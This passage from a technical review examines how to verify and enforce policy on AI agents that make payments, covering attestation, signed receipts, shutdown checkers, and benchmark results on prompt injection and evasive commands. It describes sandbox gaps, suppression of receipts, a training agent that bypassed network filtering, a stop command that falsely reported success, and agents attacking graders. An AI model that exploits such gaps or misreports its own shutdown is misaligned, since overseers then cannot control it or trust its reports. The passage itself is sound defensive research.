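To prevent this, the company can tie the payment key to the attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe systems that release confidential data only to a machine that has passed attestation, and ARA receives its secrets this way. It creates a key pair, the platform's evidence authenticates the public key, and the server encrypts the secret so that only ARA can read it. The invoice company could have the provider cancel any key the operator already holds, then send a new one the same way to a payment broker running in an enclave, which would leave the second machine without a key to make payments.

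In this arrangement, attestation supports a conclusion about the payments as well as the verifier's code. The measured program checks and makes each payment, and no other program can use the key. The company can therefore conclude that payments made with this key obeyed the $500 rule, as long as the enclave's code is correct and the hardware assumptions hold.

### Proofs that a policy was evaluated correctly

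A zero-knowledge proof can support the claim about the policy without any trust in the operator's machine. It convinces a reader that a statement is true while keeping some of the underlying information secret. For a verdict v, the operator could publish a hash p of the policy and a commitment c to the tool call. A commitment is a short value that fixes the call without revealing it. The proof would then establish this statement:

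there are a policy P and a call x such that H(P) = p, Commit(x) = c and P(x) = v

If the proof system is sound, the operator cannot feasibly produce a valid proof of a verdict that policy P would not give for call x. This holds even in case 4, where the operator controls the hardware. The company still has to know that p is the hash of the policy it agreed to, and the proof does not show that the policy is sensible.

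The proof would add little for the $500 rule alone. If the receipt gives the amount as $400, anyone can check the verdict without cryptography. A proof is more useful when the reader isn't allowed to see everything the policy used. For instance, an operator might need to show an auditor that a payment passed the fraud rules without disclosing those rules or the customer's list of suppliers.

Proving a computation usually takes far more work than running it. The extra work may be acceptable for a comparison and a search through a short list, but it is much harder to justify for a filter that uses a language model to judge each call, because the proof would have to cover the model's calculations.

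Like a signed verdict, the proof covers only the call x. A compromised harness can still dispatch a different call or never request a proof. The provider could close this gap by refusing every payment request without a proof and checking that the commitment matches the request. A company that can get the provider to do this might find it simpler to have the provider enforce the limit.

### Receipts from the service that acted

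The payment provider can also supply evidence without blocking anything. It knows which requests reached it and which ones it carried out, and it is independent of the agent's operator. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services sign receipts for the calls they receive from agents. The protocol, named Sello, works as follows for a payment:

1. The harness sends the payment request together with a token that identifies the agent. A signed field in the token contains the company's public encryption key.
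2. The provider checks the token and makes or refuses the payment.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt for the company, signs it with the provider's own key and sends it to a public log.

The company can later search the log for its token, check the signatures and decrypt the receipts. The operator can't forge a receipt without the provider's signing key. It also can't redirect a receipt to itself, because changing the encryption key would invalidate the token's signature. The log's structure makes later changes detectable, and independent witnesses sign its current state so that the log's operator can't rewrite it unnoticed.

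The log also records when each receipt arrived. Someone who steals the provider's signing key can put any date in a false receipt but cannot insert the receipt into last month's log. Sello therefore uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt predates a key's cancellation.

These receipts address the claims that an intact verifier cannot support alone. If the operator's log contains a verdict for $400 and the provider received a request for $4,000, the hash in the provider's receipt will not match the operator's record. If the verifier signed a refusal and the harness paid anyway, the provider's receipt will record a successful payment. The standard receipt includes the request only as a hash, so the company can read the amount directly only if the provider adds it in an optional field. The receipt contains no evidence about which policy or program approved the payment.

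The cryptography adds little overhead. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera measured this with a simulated log on the same machine, so the times do not include network delay.

#### Missing receipts

A service produces a receipt only for calls that reach it, so an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves the same empty log as an agent that did nothing. Figuera calls this a suppression attack. A service can also collude with the operator and sign false receipts.

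The gap is more serious for some actions than for others. Money can leave the company's account only through the bank or provider that holds it, so those few organisations can account for every payment. They must issue receipts for every request, including any that the operator makes with an ordinary access key instead of the company's token. But if a program started through `run_python` posts the customer list to a stranger's server, the receiver is the stranger, who has no reason to report it.

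The search can miss receipts too. A log can prove that it contains a particular receipt, but not that a search returned all the matching ones. Figuera gives three remedies. The log could sign a statement that the search results are complete, the company could download the whole log and search it locally, or services could send each receipt to several logs. Sello's first version does none of these by itself.

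No service was issuing Sello receipts when Figuera described the protocol in May 2026, and Figuera acknowledges that services have little reason to start. Regulation might require receipts, or payment systems might make them a condition of settlement. In the meantime, the invoice company can get much of the benefit from the provider's ordinary account statements, fetched with a login that the operator does not control. A statement may lack the token and the exact request, but it gives the amount, the recipient and the date.

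### Checking the state of the system

Some effects have no outside receiver, such as a payment provider, that can confirm them. If the company orders a misbehaving agent to stop, someone has to examine the system to find out whether every program the agent started has ended. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes an independent verifier for such questions in environments where developers test AI agents. After a shutdown, the verifier looks for running processes and pending tasks and confirms that the agent's access permissions no longer work.

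An outside check that a process has stopped does not rely on the software that shut it down. That software can be wrong, as when a coding agent's stop command reported success while the process kept running. The check can also be much simpler than the work being checked, because a program can detect whether a process is still running without analyzing the process's task.

For the invoice agent, a checker could test whether the old payment key still works, whether the model's programs can reach the provider directly, and whether any scheduled job will start the harness again. The account that runs the agent must not be able to change the checker's criteria or its results, and the company should repeat the checks when the configuration changes.

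Lu offers this as a design pattern and reports no measurements of how well it works. A successful check also confirms only the conditions it examined. If the checker looks for running processes but not scheduled jobs, a scheduled job may later restart an agent that seems to have stopped.

Timing also limits the evidence. A process list shows only what is running when it is taken, so a program could upload the customer list and exit between two checks without appearing in either. Payment records are better here because the provider keeps a history as well as the current balance.

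In cases 2 and 3, the company can run the checker under a separate account on its own server. In case 4, a checker on the operator's server has to get the list of running processes from the operator's kernel, and a dishonest operator can change that list. The customer should check systems outside the operator's control, starting with the payment provider's record of active keys.

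## What tests and measurements show

A check outside the harness should be harder to disable than one inside it, but only experiments can show how much protection that adds. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) ran the same harmful commands with an outer layer of protection on and then off. Other researchers have measured how often attacks on whole agents succeed and how much time different checks add.

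### The same commands with protection on and off

Jing's system has a policy gate, a program outside the model that allows an action, refuses it or asks for approval. A sandbox also restricts which files a command can change. Jing tested the real sandbox on a Windows computer with 94 commands that a correct policy should refuse. With the protection on, the tool or shell refused 57 of them, the approval layer refused 4, and the agent declined 5. Another 10 could not run in the test layout, 11 ran without effect, 2 gave unclear results, and 5 had an effect.

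Jing then removed the protection and repeated the test, leaving out six commands that still pointed to the live installation. That left 88 commands tested under both conditions. For 45 of them, the system refused the command with the protection on and executed it with the protection off. The reverse never occurred.

Comparing each command with itself means that a mix of easy and hard commands cannot distort the result. The statistical test for such data, McNemar's exact test, uses only the pairs that changed. If the protection made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like the two sides of a coin. The probability that all 45 changes go the same way is then

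p = 2 × (1/2)⁴⁵ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The factor of 2 accounts for changes in either direction. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful because Jing's commands belong to families of similar attempts. Even so, 45 changes in one direction and none in the other would be hard to explain by chance. The effect size, 45 of 88 (51.1%), is specific to this set of commands and would differ for another.

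The test shows that the protection worked, but not which part was responsible, because turning it off removed the sandbox and the approval layer together. The tool or shell issued 57 refusals and the approval layer issued 4, which suggests that the sandbox provided most of the protection. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of process separation, because Jing changed what the commands were permitted to do, not which process checked them. Measuring that effect would require moving only the check to a different process and keeping the rules and permissions the same.

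One of the five commands that had an effect deleted a decoy file outside the workspace. The sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the workspace but blocked deletion only on the workspace's disk volume. The command reported success and the sandbox recorded no refusal, so a check for refusals alone would have missed the deletion. In September, an agent in training at OpenAI also got past outside controls, reaching an external service through a gap in network filtering, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

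The experiment also showed how much the gate depends on the sandbox. Jing assumes that the agent cannot modify the gate, its policy file or its log. In the first attempt without protection, two commands reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing restored before repeating the test.

#### What each layer adds

A larger benchmark compares the layers using 117 commands written to get past the gate's rules:

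| Protection | Commands permitted |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Gate that matches the command's text | 43.6% |
| Full gate | 30.8% |
| Full gate and sandbox | 7.7% |

For the last row, Jing used a program that predicts the sandbox's response. The result is close to the 7.6% measured on the real sandbox, where 5 of the 66 commands that could test it had an effect, but only by coincidence. The program predicted that five of the 94 commands would have an effect, and none of them was among the five observed. It had wrongly assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing also blocks deletion.

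Putting the rule in the model's instructions worked much worse. Jing told three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to require approval before any dangerous action. They permitted between 89.8% and 100% of the commands in a smaller sample of 59 evasive ones.

Another of Jing's comparisons covers files that the agent might alter after the gate approves them but before they run. In 31 cases of altered files and misused approvals, checking the file's hash a second time just before execution raised the share that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The share of evasive commands permitted stayed at 30.8%, so that figure alone does not show the benefit of the second check.

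### Equal scores with different guarantees

Researchers usually summarise a defence by its attack-success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. Yin (2026) argues in *The Same Zero* that two defences with the same rate can offer different guarantees. Yin classifies a defence by what its verdict is based on, such as the model's own statement, a fixed rule or an independent record, and uses this classification to predict how the defence will fail.

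Yin tested two defences on an agent whose memory contained text from an attacker. The gate-based defence allows a high-risk tool call only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and then checks the arguments against permitted values. The prompt-based defence tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content and adds a keyword filter. Yin tested each defence in 360 attack runs and on 20 harmless tasks.

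| Result | Gate-based | Prompt-based |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0% | 0% |
| Attack runs in which the model proposed the harmful call | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With the gate-based defence, the attacker's text often persuaded the model but could not create the confirmation record the gate required. With the prompt-based defence, the model usually proposed no harmful call, and most of the calls it did propose lacked the arguments needed to run. The zero result for the prompt-based defence depends on how one model responds to one prompt.

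Yin did not break the prompt's protection in this setting, even with seven rounds of attacks that adapted to earlier refusals, so its weakness there is still a prediction. Results are mixed on AgentDojo, the benchmark that puts text meant to redirect the agent in tool results. In its banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 25 of 576 runs without a defence, 11 with the prompt-based defence and 3 with the gate-based one. The difference between 11 and 3 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the travel, workspace and Slack tasks, the gate-based defence had no clear advantage over no defence.

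The gate-based guarantee also did not cover password changes, and all three successful attacks in the banking tasks changed a password. The gate classed these changes as high-risk, but its rule checked the recipient against an approved list. A password change has no recipient, so the rule let the call through. A gate that refused calls it could not evaluate would have blocked all three attacks. The guarantee is strongest for actions like the invoice company's payments, where someone can list every legitimate recipient in advance.

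In one test in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, full enforcement reduced the attack-success rate from 18.5% without a defence to 0% in 750 trials. Full enforcement included cryptographic checks, but the zero came from a simpler filter that blocked requests from sources already labelled untrusted before the model ran. The same setting also blocked every harmless privileged request from a user or tool. The 95% confidence interval for the attack-success rate extends only to 0.5%, but it applies only to further attacks like those tested.

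### Tests that leave the harness intact

Suppose the invoice company tests its original filter and its separate verifier with thousands of invoices that contain hidden instructions. Let D(c, m) be the verdict on a call c when the memory that holds the rule is in state m. The filter uses the harness's memory h, and the verifier uses its own memory v. Both contain the $500 limit and the same code, so

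D(c, h) = D(c, v) for every call c.

If the harness follows both, their attack-success rates will be the same no matter how many invoices the company adds. The rates can differ only if something changes h, and text that the harness only parses does not change h.

To distinguish the designs, a test must include interference with the harness. The company could build a test copy of its agent with a test payment account and a component that behaves like a hostile plugin. For a $4,000 payment, the designs described earlier should give these results:

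| Test condition | Filter in the harness | Separate verifier, key in the harness | Broker with the only key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Other code changes a limit stored in the harness | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| Other code makes the payment directly | Paid | Paid | Refused |

These are predictions based on the designs, not measurements. Jing rules out changes to the gate, and Yin's attackers supply only text, so neither experiment covers the last two rows. Their results apply to case 1 and, where the agent runs commands, to parts of case 2. A high score on such a test does not support keeping the filter in the same process as an untrusted plugin.

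### Judging outcomes by what happened

A test also needs a reliable way to decide whether an attack succeeded. An agent's transcript, like a signed verdict, may not match what happened. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures attack success by the effects on the computer as well as by the transcript. In each of its 450 tasks, a user makes a harmless request, and a file, web page or other resource contains an attacker's instructions.

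Each run starts in a fresh Windows container. A checking program written for the task examines the agent's actions and the final state of the environment. When the tools' output does not show what happened, the program can also use Event Tracing for Windows, a logging system that records events such as new processes and network connections. An attack counts as successful only if this evidence confirms the intended effect, so agreeing to a harmful request or trying and failing to carry it out does not count.

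Kuang and colleagues combined three models with three harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw) and ran every task once with each combination. Attacks succeeded in 1,517 of the 4,050 runs, or 37.5%. The rate was 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4% for Claude Opus 5. The average rates for the harnesses differed by only 5.4 percentage points. This small difference is weak evidence about where to put a check, because the harnesses differ in many other ways.

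Kuang and colleagues kept a task only if its attack had worked in at least two of three trial runs on one configuration. This favours effective attacks, so the overall rate does not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. A model with a low average rate can also have a serious weakness. Claude Opus 5 resisted most attacks, but attacks that arrived through network access and aimed to destroy data or systems succeeded in 17 of 30 runs.

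*EvoRiskBench* measures outcomes better by checking system events, but it does not test hostile plugins. Kuang and colleagues exclude attackers who can alter the harness or forge evidence, so the benchmark cannot distinguish a filter from a verifier either.

Yin's work shows why independent evidence matters even without such an attacker. AgentDojo's own checks had missed 11 attacks in which the agent made or redirected a transfer to the attacker's account. The program that grades an agent also needs to be isolated from the agent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten benchmarks and found that code patches did not reliably protect graders that ran in the same process as the agent.

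For the invoice agent, the equivalent of a system event is an entry in the provider's test account. A tester should count an attack as blocked only if no payment appears there, whatever the harness's log contains.

### How much time a check adds

Checks inside the harness are fast. Microsoft, which develops the Agent Governance Toolkit, reports that the toolkit evaluates a policy in less than 0.1 milliseconds, and describes this as the full overhead for one agent in one process. It also reports 1 to 3 milliseconds for checking a signature and 1 to 10 for a network round trip, but these apply to messages between agents and to distributed systems. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) gives independent figures of the same order for checks inside another agent framework, with means of 0.11 to 0.26 milliseconds per call.

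Starting a new process takes far longer. Zhou measured a median of 142 to 145 milliseconds to start CATP's command-line program with no policy in place. Enforcing a policy and saving the record bring the total to about 230 milliseconds. Much of the start-up time may come from loading the Node.js runtime, so a small compiled verifier could start faster. The External Verifier Contract has the same kind of delay because it starts a new verifier for every decision.

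A verifier that keeps running avoids the start-up time, which Jing found made up most of the time taken by short command-line checks. The harness can reach such a verifier through a local socket. A local message does not cross a network, so Microsoft's figure of 1 to 10 milliseconds is a cautious estimate of the delay. However, a running verifier keeps its memory between requests, so a fault caused by one request can affect later ones.

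The model takes much longer than any of these checks. *ActPlane* (2026) puts one model turn at 2 to 10 seconds. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), requests that needed calls to two hosted models or model roles took about 9 to 15 seconds.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a session may involve dozens to hundreds of tool calls. Suppose the invoice agent makes 200 calls, one per model turn, and each turn takes 5 seconds. The model then takes 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes. A check that takes c seconds per call adds n × c seconds over n calls, or c / 5 of the model's time.

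| Check | Time per call | Time for 200 calls | Share of model time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation in the harness (Microsoft) | Under 0.1 ms | Under 0.02 s | Under 0.002% |
| Network round trip to a running verifier (Microsoft) | 1–10 ms | 0.2–2 s | 0.02–0.2% |
| Network round trip and signature check (Microsoft) | 2–13 ms | 0.4–2.6 s | 0.04–0.26% |
| Broker that obtains a temporary credential (He and Yu) | 28–137 ms | 5.6–27 s | 0.6–2.7% |
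| New process with enforcement and a saved record (Zhou) | About 230 ms | About 46 s | About 4.6% |
| Second model that takes as long as the first | 5 s | 1,000 s | 100% |

With a faster model that takes 2 seconds per turn, the new process would add 11.5% to the turn time instead of 4.6%. The share also rises if the model requests several calls in one turn. Even then, moving a simple rule to a running verifier takes far less time than asking another model to judge each call. Asking a model also costs money, an average of $0.22 per decision across the three models that Jing tested, or $44 for 200 calls. The most expensive of the three cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest.

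Two working systems support the low estimates. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports median times in a real product of 1.3 milliseconds for an approval check and 6.3 milliseconds for writing an audit record to a database. Such checks took well under 0.2% of the total time. *ActPlane* applies its rules in the operating system, and 32 rules added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's recorded actions. Its measurements cover only operations that no rule blocked.

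A poorly designed log can add more delay than a process boundary. Jing's system originally searched its log from the beginning to find a recent approval, which took 164 milliseconds once the log had 50,000 lines. At that rate, the searches for 200 calls would take 33 seconds. Searching backwards from the end reduced the time to 0.83 milliseconds. Jing's first log also lost 9.7% of records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.3% when eight did. Adding a lock and forcing each record to disk stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

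*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that attackers can exploit harnesses that save time by reusing earlier verdicts or skipping checks on calls that seem harmless. For example, if the harness reused an approval for a $400 payment to Acme, later payments would bypass the $2,000 daily limit. These shortcuts would save the company only a few milliseconds per call, too little to justify the risk.

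Wrongly refused work is likely to be a bigger problem than delay. Jing's full system refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), although the gate refused none. The gate approved some tasks that the sandbox then blocked, because the gate allowed changes in the workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed them only in the folder where the session was running. A company that combines a verifier with a sandbox should derive both sets of permissions from one list and test them with ordinary work as well as attacks.
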